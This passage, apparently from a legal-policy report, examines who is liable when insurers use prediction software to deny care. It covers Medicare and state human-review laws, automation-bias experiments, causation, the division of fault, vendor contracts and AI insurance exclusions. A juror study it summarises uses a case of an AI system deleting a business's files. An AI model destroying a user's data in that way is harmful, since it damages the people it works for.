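Under federal regulation 42 CFR 422.566(d), reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, a denial on medical grounds "must be reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health care professional" before the insurer issues it. The reviewer must have suitable expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, and a license from any state. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), the insurer must base the decision on the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

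Together, these rules should mean that a signature alone does not count as review. But the first requires a professional to review the decision, and the second does not specify who must read the notes. An insurer could therefore argue that its software took the notes into account and that a nurse then reviewed the result.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services left less room for that argument in a 2024 memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. Insurers may use software to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but they may not end her coverage because of the estimate alone. Before sending notice that coverage will end, the insurer must reassess the patient and establish that she no longer needs that level of care. The hip-fracture patient was entitled to at least two days' notice,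 so an insurer ending her coverage on day 17 had to reassess her by about day 15. If nobody did, the denial broke the rule no matter who signed it.

The memo also bars insurers from using AI to change their coverage criteria over time, because they must publish any criteria of their own on a free public website. Its answers on algorithms do not require an insurer to tell a patient that a program helped decide her case.

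CMS enforces these rules. A patient generally can't sue for damages under them, but she can use them in the fast appeal, where the insurer must prove that ending coverage is correct and explain its reasons in detail. An insurer whose only evidence is a prediction should lose. Regulators have added little since. The Trump administration did not finalize rules proposed in 2024 on bias in these insurers' AI, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

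### A fresh decision on appeal

ERISA requires private employers' plans to give members a "full and fair" review of their claims. KFF notes that no federal guidance explains what this means when an insurer uses AI. Even so, the Labor Department's older claims regulation comes closest in American law to requiring a fresh decision. When a member appeals, the plan must assign a reviewer who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer may not defer to the denial, and must consult a health professional if the denial depended on medical judgment.

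This protection starts only when a patient appeals, which few do. The regulation also doesn't prohibit the new reviewer from relying on the same software-written summary the first reviewer used, so both can miss the same omission.

The Labor Department can sue over bulk denials. It accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims without judging medical necessity in each case, and the settlement created a fund for members whose claims the company had improperly denied. The fund repaid benefits, which helps members who were billed for care but not those who went without it.

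### The operative words in state law

The table compares the Medicare Advantage rules with the laws of five states. None of the six appears to give patients a new right to sue over a violation.

| Law | Who must decide a medical denial | What the insurer must disclose | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | The insurer, after a qualified professional's review | Its own coverage criteria, on a public website | CMS |
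| California, SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Its policies on using the tool; the reasons for a denial; the reviewer's name and telephone number, to the doctor | State managed care and insurance regulators |
| Texas, SB 815 | A person, since software may not make the denial even partly | The reasons, the clinical basis and the source of the screening criteria | Insurance commissioner |
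| Arizona, HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, using independent medical judgment | Nothing specific to software | Insurance department |
| Maryland, HB 820 | A clinician, whose judgment the tool may not replace | Whether it used AI in denials, in quarterly reports to the regulator | Insurance commissioner |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | A clinician, since AI may not be the sole basis | Its use of AI, to the regulator, doctors, members and the public | Insurance department |

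The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) comes close to requiring that the reviewer read the record. Under the law, a tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software can still approve requests. The regulator can inspect the tool and fine a plan for each failure, and a willful violation is a crime.

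If the hip-fracture patient had a plan regulated by California, another rule in the same section of the state's code could matter more to her than the one on software. An insurer may not stop care already under way until the treating doctor has agreed on a care plan suited to the patient's needs, so her doctor's refusal to agree would carry legal weight.

SB 1120 also requires insurers to ensure that a tool "does not directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". Read literally, this standard is stricter than reasonable care. The section does not let patients sue to enforce it, but California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A patient who can already sue for careless review could therefore rely on the violation to show negligence.

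The Texas law looks stricter still because it bars insurers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Its definition of such a system covers fixed rules as well as AI. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would also have barred insurers from using a system to "suggest" or "assist in making" a denial. Legislators dropped those words, so insurers have a good argument that a reviewer may read a program's recommendation and then adopt it. A patient would answer that if reviewers nearly always adopt a system's recommendations, the system has partly made the denials. The insurance commissioner may audit these systems at any time, and so may be the first to decide who is right.

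Nebraska's "sole basis" test is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can point to almost anything else that contributed, including a signature. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly restricts significant decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank decided on the loan. The EU's highest court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By that reasoning, whoever produces a predicted discharge date would be making the decision if the insurer nearly always follows it. None of the American state laws discussed here defines "sole basis" that way.

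### The laws of 2026

In 2026, seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026) by RISE Health, which runs conferences for insurers. Six of the laws cover requests for care. Illinois's law, which takes effect in 2028, covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed.

Washington's law, in force since June, resembles California's. A licensed professional must evaluate each denial by reviewing the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The insurer must tell the patient and her doctor the reviewer's credentials and specialties. It must also report each year the percentage of its prior authorization denials that AI helped make, which is missing from the national figures.

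Utah's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires "independent medical judgment" and forbids reviewers from relying solely on "recommendations from any other source". Arizona uses nearly the same wording. These two states come nearest to requiring a fresh decision, because a reviewer who could lose her job for disagreeing with a program isn't exercising independent judgment. But a court or regulator would have to infer from the word "independent" that the law protects her from being fired for disagreeing.

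Iowa, like Nebraska, only forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial. From January, Georgia requires a clinical peer to "participate" in the review, which could mean very little in practice, and forbids software to override the peer's judgment. Alabama's law, which took effect in October, requires insurers to certify every year that they monitor their tools' accuracy. From January, Colorado requires periodic audits, and its law also covers firms that review requests on insurers' behalf. Connecticut instead announced AI rules for its state employees' health plans in September, as Golvala (2026) reports in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*.

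### Could Washington override the state laws?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules on AI. Most attempts so far have come from the executive branch, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces them. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's general AI act. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

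The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. It would preserve state rules for deployers, so the human-review laws would probably survive. The bill's effect on an insurer that builds its own program is less clear, because that insurer is also a developer. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants it to preserve any state law that protects people better than the federal one. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws.

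The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state insurance regulators an older defense against federal preemption. Under the Act, a general federal statute does not displace a state law that regulates insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress can override that rule, but only by making its intention clear.

KFF reports that the White House plan would stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's "unlawful conduct" involving their models. A vendor could argue that this protects it when an insurer uses its tool to break a state's rule on human review. States could still enforce their general fraud and consumer protection laws.

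Even without a new federal statute, these state laws do not protect Medicare Advantage members or most workers with employer coverage, whose employers' plans pay claims themselves. The laws mainly protect people who buy their own policies or whose employers buy insurance for them.

### Will a person who reads the record catch the mistake?

Laws that require a clinician to read the record depend on the clinician noticing when the software is wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it, give reason to doubt that clinicians will notice.

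*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for doctors who received sound advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Some of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice on those three cases, but the result still shows that training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice.

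Experience helps reviewers somewhat in catching an automated system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct on 20 percent of scans and the most experienced on 46 percent.

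Showing reviewers an explanation of a program's recommendation may not help them much in spotting a bad one. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure correctly 73 percent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 points. Adding a picture that highlighted what had influenced the model reduced that loss by only about two points, which could have been chance.

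These studies concern diagnosis, where the clinician wants to be right and the patient's interest is clear. An insurer's reviewer works under time limits for a company that saves money by denying claims, so the errors may well be worse when the program recommends denial. But a coverage reviewer applies written criteria to a file, which may be easier to check than a scan.

Evidence from public administration is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. That counts against special deference to machines, but a reviewer who defers to mistaken advice from either source will still sign the denial.

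The order of steps in a review may matter more than whether the program explains its answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the program made them think first, for example by having them choose before it showed its answer. They also liked those versions least. A claims reviewer could similarly record whether the patient can walk safely before seeing the predicted date. None of the state laws above requires this.

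### Should the signature carry the liability?

A simple rule would make whoever signs a denial liable for it, instead of the software's developer. The reviewer is the last person who can stop a wrongful denial, has the training to recognize one, and can open the patient's record, which the developer often cannot. A reviewer who might have to pay for a careless signature has a reason to read before signing. Patients would also not have to argue about how the program worked. Medicine already treats signatures this way in other settings. For example, a radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it even if software marked the scan.

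The objection is that the signer may have had no real power over the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Blame falls on the nearest human operator, which protects the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators. An indicator light had led them to believe that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The surgeon who used Cerner's ordering software was in a similar position, because her screen showed the wrong start time.

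An insurer's care coordinator fits Elish's description if her employer scores her on how closely she follows the program's predictions. Making her liable would punish her for following predictions that her employer pressed her to follow. It would do little to change the prediction, the screen or the scoring, because the people who control them would not be liable.

The objection is weaker for a well-paid medical director who signs batches of denials without opening them. A doctor can refuse to sign what he has not read, and a medical board can reasonably expect him to refuse. Liability also depends on who employs the signer. Employers normally have to pay for their employees' negligence, so an insurer would remain liable for its own staff where state law allows the suit. It could escape liability if the reviewer worked for a contractor, as PacifiCare did when Bright's doctors refused Elsie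 Martin's treatment. The system's developer would escape liability in both cases, even if it had designed a screen that encouraged people to sign without reading.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight assigned to them. He argues that the requirement therefore makes faulty tools look safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame. He proposes that, before adopting a tool, an agency should have to show that its staff can catch the tool's errors.

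The same test would work in court when an insurer relies on a reviewer's signature. The insurer, unlike the patient, already has records of how long reviewers spent on files and how often they overruled the program. If reviewers regularly extended stays past the predicted date without being penalized, a court has good reason to treat the denial as the reviewer's own. If they almost never did, the signature is weak evidence that a person made the decision, unless the insurer can show that the predictions were nearly always right.

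## Proving causation and dividing the loss

A reviewer who signs denials without opening the files is not liable for an injury that would have happened anyway. The hip-fracture patient has to prove that losing coverage on day 17 caused her fall on day 20. If she wants damages from the developer, she also has to prove that the software caused her to lose coverage. The court then divides the loss among the parties who caused it.

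### Would she have fallen anyway?

Under the usual but-for test, the patient must show that, more likely than not, she would not have been injured without the insurer's carelessness. She may be unable to show this because a careful reviewer might also have ended her coverage on day 17, or because she might have stayed the extra 14 days and fallen in the facility, since frail people fall there too.

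Suppose 10 in 100 patients like her would fall at home over those two weeks, and 6 in 100 would fall in a facility. Staying would have prevented four of the ten falls, so there is a 40 percent chance that going home caused her fall, and she loses. On statistics alone, she wins only if the risk at home is more than twice the risk in the facility. The details of her fall can matter more than averages. If she fell while getting up alone at night, and the facility's notes show that a nurse always steadied her when she stood, a jury could easily find that she would not have fallen there.

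The but-for test produces an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose an insurer ended a patient's coverage and, that same morning, her doctor carelessly ordered her home without knowing that the coverage had ended. Either act would have sent her home, so each party could argue that its own mistake made no difference. Courts avoid this result by asking whether each act was a substantial factor in the harm, as the California court did in *Wilson*. This test seldom helps a patient who can point to only one possible cause, because California courts generally treat it as including the but-for test.

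Some states would compensate her for the lost 40 percent chance. Under the loss of a chance doctrine, a patient can recover for reduced odds of a good outcome even if that outcome was never likely. The highest court in Massachusetts adopted it in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a suit over a doctor who for years did not order tests that might have found a man's stomach cancer. The jury valued the death at $875,000 and put his lost chance of survival at 37.5 percent, so the damages for that lost chance were $328,125. A similar calculation would give the hip-fracture patient $80,000 of her $200,000. But the court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, and the Texas Supreme Court has rejected the doctrine. An insurer would argue that a coverage decision is not malpractice, as California courts have held.

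### Did someone else break the chain?

The insurer will blame whatever happened between its denial and the fall. A later act relieves the insurer of liability only if it is a superseding cause, meaning one so independent or unforeseeable that the law treats it as the real cause. An act does not qualify if the denial made it likely.

The doctor's discharge order is the obvious candidate for a superseding cause. If the doctor wrote it because the patient's coverage had ended, the insurer should have expected it, and the order does not break the chain of causation. If the doctor examined her and judged her ready to go home, *Wickline* favors the insurer. If the doctor confused her chart with another patient's, the order would probably be a superseding cause, because nothing about the denial made that mistake likely.

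The insurer can also argue that she should have appealed, since nearly all appeals over skilled nursing admissions succeed. But that argument suggests that its own denial was wrong. The health law scholar Michelle Mello says in a Stanford Medicine interview that many health systems lack the staff to appeal every case. The insurer also knows that few patients appeal, so her failure to do so was foreseeable and is unlikely to count as a superseding cause.

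Her failure to appeal is more likely to reduce her damages. In most states, a jury that put 10 percent of the fault on her would cut her award from $200,000 to $180,000. Many of those states give her nothing once her share reaches 50 or 51 percent, and a few other states give her nothing if she is at fault at all. She also has to take reasonable steps to limit her loss, and the insurer may ask why she did not pay the $7,000 for the extra days herself. A court is unlikely to blame her if she did not have the money. If she had it and knew that going home was dangerous, a jury might reduce her award, although she could reply that the insurer owed the money.

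### Did the software cause the denial?

Whether the software caused the denial and whether the denial caused the fall are separate questions. A reviewer might have misread the therapist's notes and decided to end coverage before looking at the prediction. The denial could then have caused the fall even though the software did not affect the decision. Or the prediction might have led to the denial, but the patient might have fallen in the facility even if coverage had continued.

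In a suit against the insurer for careless review, the patient has to prove only that the denial caused the fall, because the insurer is responsible for its decisions however it makes them. In a suit against the developer, she has to prove both that the program caused the denial and that the denial caused the fall. She also has to show that the defect affected the decision, for example that the reviewer would have extended her stay if the program had shown a range of 10 to 30 days instead of one number. Three of the Cigna plaintiffs could not bring their fiduciary claim because PxDx had not processed their insurance claims.

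The insurer's records are the best evidence of what the software did. A log can record when the prediction appeared on the reviewer's screen, which documents the reviewer opened, and when the reviewer entered a decision. If the reviewer entered the predicted date ten seconds after seeing it and never opened the notes, the prediction very probably determined the denial. A match between the predicted and final dates is weaker evidence by itself, because a careful reviewer might have chosen the same date.

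Override rates, which show how often reviewers depart from the tool, also need a comparison with the decisions reviewers would make without it. Suppose reviewers ended coverage on the predicted date for 950 of 1,000 patients. If reviewers who never saw a prediction would have chosen that date for 900 of them, the tool changed about 50 decisions, and the chance that the patient's was one of them is about 5 percent. If they would have chosen it for only 300, the tool changed about 650 decisions, and the chance is about 68 percent, so it is more likely than not that the tool changed hers.

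The comparison requires decisions that reviewers made without the tool. An insurer should have some from before it adopted the software. In a 2026 discovery order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (D. Minn.), Magistrate Judge Elkins accepted that earlier records could be circumstantial evidence. She refused to order records from rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where the company does not use the nH Predict software, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that the records were relevant. A plaintiff trying to prove what the software changed should want those records because they show how the same company decides without it, although patients in those hospitals have different needs.

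Duffourc and Gerke warn that when a system is a black box, meaning nobody can inspect its reasoning, it may be impossible to link a harmful output to a legally responsible party. They cite a program trained on pneumonia records that rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care and they had done well. The hip-fracture patient can prove that a prediction led to her denial without knowing why the tool predicted 16 days. But not knowing makes it harder to prove the next step, that a faulty design produced the number.

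The patient may not have the evidence, or it may not exist. Developers often hold the logs and performance data needed to explain a failure, according to the lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* reports that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are. The patient's lawyer should therefore write to the insurer and the developer early and ask them to preserve their records. American courts can punish a company that destroys or withholds evidence. The European directive goes further by requiring courts to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence.

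### How jurors assign fault

When several parties cause an injury, the jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. Nobody appears to have tested how jurors judge an insurer's reviewer, but several experiments have asked people to judge doctors who used AI.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans, using a case about a chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. For a nonstandard dose, the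 ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers treated as equivalent. German doctors, who stood in for the experts that German courts appoint, also preferred accepting standard advice.

Following software therefore helps a doctor most when its advice agrees with ordinary practice. An insurer could use this point to defend a reviewer who cut off care in line with both the prediction and Medicare's criteria. The defense would be much weaker if the prediction departed from what therapists would normally recommend.

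Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had overlooked a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had detected the problem. Telling them the AI's error rates made them less likely to do so, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. By analogy, a reviewer who refused more days of care after the program had recommended them would be more likely to be held liable.

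Blame also depends on when a reviewer sees the AI's output. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 study in which mock jurors judged another radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found that he had failed in his duty when he read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53 percent when he made the same mistake after reading it both before and after the alert. A claims reviewer who recorded a judgment before seeing the predicted date might also be blamed less. But an insurer could abuse this effect by adding a first review that has no influence on its decisions.

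Jurors sometimes blame the software itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in cases about generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's files. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it.

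Much of that shift came from participants raising everyone's share in proportion. After adjusting for this, they still assigned extra blame to the victim or the user in 27 percent of the answers. One participant who had given the victim 10 percent and the AI 15 percent raised the victim's share to 25 percent. On a $500,000 loss, that change would cost the victim $75,000. Jurors might similarly shift blame to a patient who did not appeal, although none of the experiment's cases involved a denial of coverage.

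### Dividing $500,000

Suppose the fall caused $500,000 in harm, more than assumed so far, and the patient had bought her own policy, so federal law does not block her suit. The jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the insurer, 30 percent to the developer and 20 percent to her treating doctor.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, which is $250,000 for the insurer, $150,000 for the developer and $100,000 for the doctor. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole $500,000 from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can then sue the others for contribution, meaning their shares. If the insurer paid everything, it could recover $150,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the doctor.

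A defendant can also owe a share that the jury assigned to someone else. Under vicarious liability, a company can owe the shares of its employees and sometimes its agents. If a company has a nondelegable duty, it remains responsible for that duty even after hiring a contractor to carry it out. If either rule made the insurer liable for the developer's share, the insurer would owe $400,000 and could then try to recover $150,000 from the developer.

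These rules all produce the same final split when all three parties can pay. They differ in who must pursue whom for payment and in who bears the unpaid share if one party cannot pay. The table shows the results if the developer is insolvent.

| Rule | Patient collects | Insurer pays | Doctor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $350,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $500,000 | $357,143 | $142,857 |
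| Joint liability only for a defendant with at least 50% of the fault | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint liability only for a defendant with more than 50% | $350,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| California's rule, if $300,000 of the loss is economic | $440,000 | $314,286 | $125,714 |
| Several liability, but the insurer answers for the developer | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |

The figures in the joint and several row hold only if the insurer and the doctor share the missing $150,000 in proportion to their fault, five to two. Nguyen and colleagues report that American law usually divides a shortfall this way. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and distress.

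Many states set a threshold share of fault for joint liability, so in the example one percentage point can decide whether the patient gets the missing $150,000. Vicarious liability can raise a defendant's share above the threshold. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the court added an employee's 19 percent to the employer's 45 percent, and the 64 percent total exceeded the state's 60 percent threshold. An insurer held liable for its developer's 30 percent would have an 80 percent share and owe the whole loss under any of these thresholds.

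It is unclear whether the insurer would be liable for its developer's fault. Companies are generally not liable for the negligence of independent contractors, and the family in *Martin* lost because of California's bar on vicarious liability. The patient has a better case if the developer's staff also made coverage decisions for the insurer, because they then look like the insurer's agents. Nguyen and colleagues describe an argument for treating an AI system as an employee, which would make the company that deploys it liable for the AI's entire share of the blame. The company could not then reduce its liability by replacing a human reviewer with a program.

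In many real cases, the insurer rather than the developer will not pay, because ERISA or the Medicare Advantage clause protects the insurer. Suppose the insurer is immune, the doctor and developer are solvent, and federal law allows the claim against the developer. Under several liability, if the jury can still assign 50 percent of the fault to the insurer, the patient collects $250,000. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the full $500,000 from the doctor, who was 20 percent at fault and would probably have no claim against the insurer. Illinois spreads an immune party's share among the others in contribution claims. Utah does so only when the immune parties' shares total less than 40 percent, so its rule would not help this patient.

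A new Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers of some decision software according to their relative fault, but it applies only to suits under the state's antidiscrimination law.

### What vendor contracts do with the loss

The contract between the insurer and its vendor can move the loss from one to the other, even after a jury has assigned each a percentage. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that liability limits, indemnities and disclaimers distance AI developers from the harm their products cause.

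Health care vendors typically try to disclaim responsibility for their AI's output, especially if the customer has modified the model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. They may also limit any indemnity to authorized uses and cap their liability. If a contract allows a tool only for planning care, an insurer that used it to end coverage might recover nothing from the vendor. For buyers, Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends strong vendor indemnities, and Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, call careful license negotiation an important way for health care organizations to reduce their risk.

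Suppose the insurer pays the patient $500,000 under joint and several liability and recovers $100,000 from the doctor. If no contract affects the split, the insurer also recovers $150,000 from the developer and bears $250,000. If a contract caps the developer's total liability to the insurer at one year's fees, $60,000, the insurer bears $340,000. If the insurer promised to indemnify the developer, the insurer bears $400,000. If the developer promised to cover every loss from the use of its tool, the insurer might bear nothing.

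The contract's terms do not bind the patient, who did not sign it. She can still sue the developer for its full share of the loss, even if the developer disclaimed liability to the insurer. Such contracts also give doctors little protection. Medical Economics (2026) notes that broad vendor disclaimers are standard and that in most states the physician remains responsible for any recommendation that reaches the patient.

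### Who insures the loss

An indemnity from a small developer is worth little unless the developer has insurance. General liability policies cover injuries to outsiders, and errors-and-omissions policies cover mistakes in professional work. Until recently, most of these policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers worry about one error producing thousands of identical claims at once. A cut-off for care set a few days too early would produce such claims from patients.

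In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" such AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers a learning system trained on data that can "create content or responses", including text. A language model that summarizes records clearly fits. Software that follows fixed rules does not, because it isn't trained on data. A tool that outputs a number, such as "16 days", is arguable, since the number could count as a response.

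A wrong coverage decision is more likely to fall under an errors-and-omissions policy. The insurer Berkley introduced a much wider exclusion for these policies in 2025. The exclusion applies to any use or development of AI and to the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Berkley also wrote it for fiduciary liability policies, which would normally cover a claim like the one against Cigna.

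Nobody has a good count of how many policies now contain these exclusions. In July 2026, one of the drafters of the standard forms did not know how many carriers were using them. State regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to a report cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

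Coverage usually depends more on the kind of claim than on the technology, according to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, so the patient's lawyer has reason to word the complaint carefully. The health insurer's own policy may pay if the lawyer alleges that a reviewer failed to read the patient's notes, but the carrier may invoke its AI exclusion if the lawyer alleges that an algorithm cut off her care. Even in the first case, the carrier would argue that the loss arose from AI, and courts have yet to settle how far that argument goes.

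A reviewer who signs in batches may also have trouble with insurance coverage. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that even without an AI exclusion, a carrier may argue that someone who relied on unchecked AI output never provided a "professional service." The treating doctor's coverage is safer for now. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion. In Britain, Medical Protection, which defends doctors, does not assist with claims over fully autonomous AI or defects in AI products.

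Some companies now sell separate AI liability policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. Creekmore proposes in a law review comment that Medicare require its private plans that use AI tools to carry AI insurance. A $50 million policy would cover 100 patients harmed as badly as the woman in the example.

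## How liability changes what insurers and developers build

Insurers and developers decide how much to spend on preventing wrongful denials long before a jury divides the loss from one. An insurer that expects to pay for the injuries its denials cause has a reason to spend more. That incentive is weaker if federal law blocks patients' suits or a contract shifts the loss to someone else.

### Five safeguards and who can build them

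| Safeguard | Who can build it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the record is complete before a denial | The developer programs the check, the insurer asks for what is missing, and the treating doctor sends it | Staff time and a slower answer |
| Abstaining, so that the program makes no recommendation on a hard case and passes it to a doctor | The developer, if the insurer employs doctors with time to read | The doctor's time |
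| Logging when reviewers override the program | The developer builds the log and the insurer keeps it | Little money, but the log can become evidence against both |
| Auditing a sample of denials that nobody appealed | The insurer or a regulator | Doctors' time, and payment for any care the insurer turns out to owe |
| Continuing care during an appeal | The insurer | Days of care it may not owe |

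A coverage request can leave out information that matters to the decision. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), an insurer covers imaging if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2 percent. Counting every diagnosis the patient might have, the risk is 5.57 percent, so the insurer should approve. But the doctor's office codes the request as acid reflux and muscle pain, which together have a 70 percent probability. The insurer's rule therefore leaves out the other possible diagnoses, which make up the remaining 30 percent and presumably carry most of the danger. With a completeness check, the insurer would ask about those diagnoses before refusing.

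*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking for information from passing a case to a doctor. If the therapist's notes are missing from the hip-fracture patient's file, the program should request them, but if the notes contradict each other, a doctor should read them. A program that can only answer or abstain would send the file to a doctor in both cases, and the doctor might then decide from an incomplete form, as Medi-Cal's reviewer did with Lois Wickline.

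Abstaining can also lead to errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the overall harm from bad advice but increased false negatives, such as missed diagnoses, because of how clinicians reacted when the AI abstained. A claims reviewer might similarly take a missing recommendation as a sign that the patient needs nothing more. The screen should therefore show why the program made no recommendation.

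Logs are inexpensive, but the firms that build them have a reason to leave out information. Chan (2026) argues in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that liability for medical AI depends on what the legally usable record shows, and that developers can design the record as well as the recommendations. A log that stores the final decision, but not when the reviewer saw the prediction or which notes she opened, protects the developer and the insurer if the patient sues.

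An insurer that audits unappealed denials will find some care it owes but has not paid for, so it may prefer not to audit them. Continuing care during an appeal would have helped the hip-fracture patient most directly. At $500 a day, four more days would have cost her insurer $2,000, and she would have been in the facility on day 20 instead of at home, where she fell. If appealing cost patients nothing, more of them would appeal, including some with weak cases, so the insurer would also pay for days it did not owe.

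### How much care is enough

Economists and judges use the Hand formula to decide which precautions a careful firm should take. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave the barge unattended. Under the formula, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Some scholars treat the formula as the definition of negligence, but others dispute it, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

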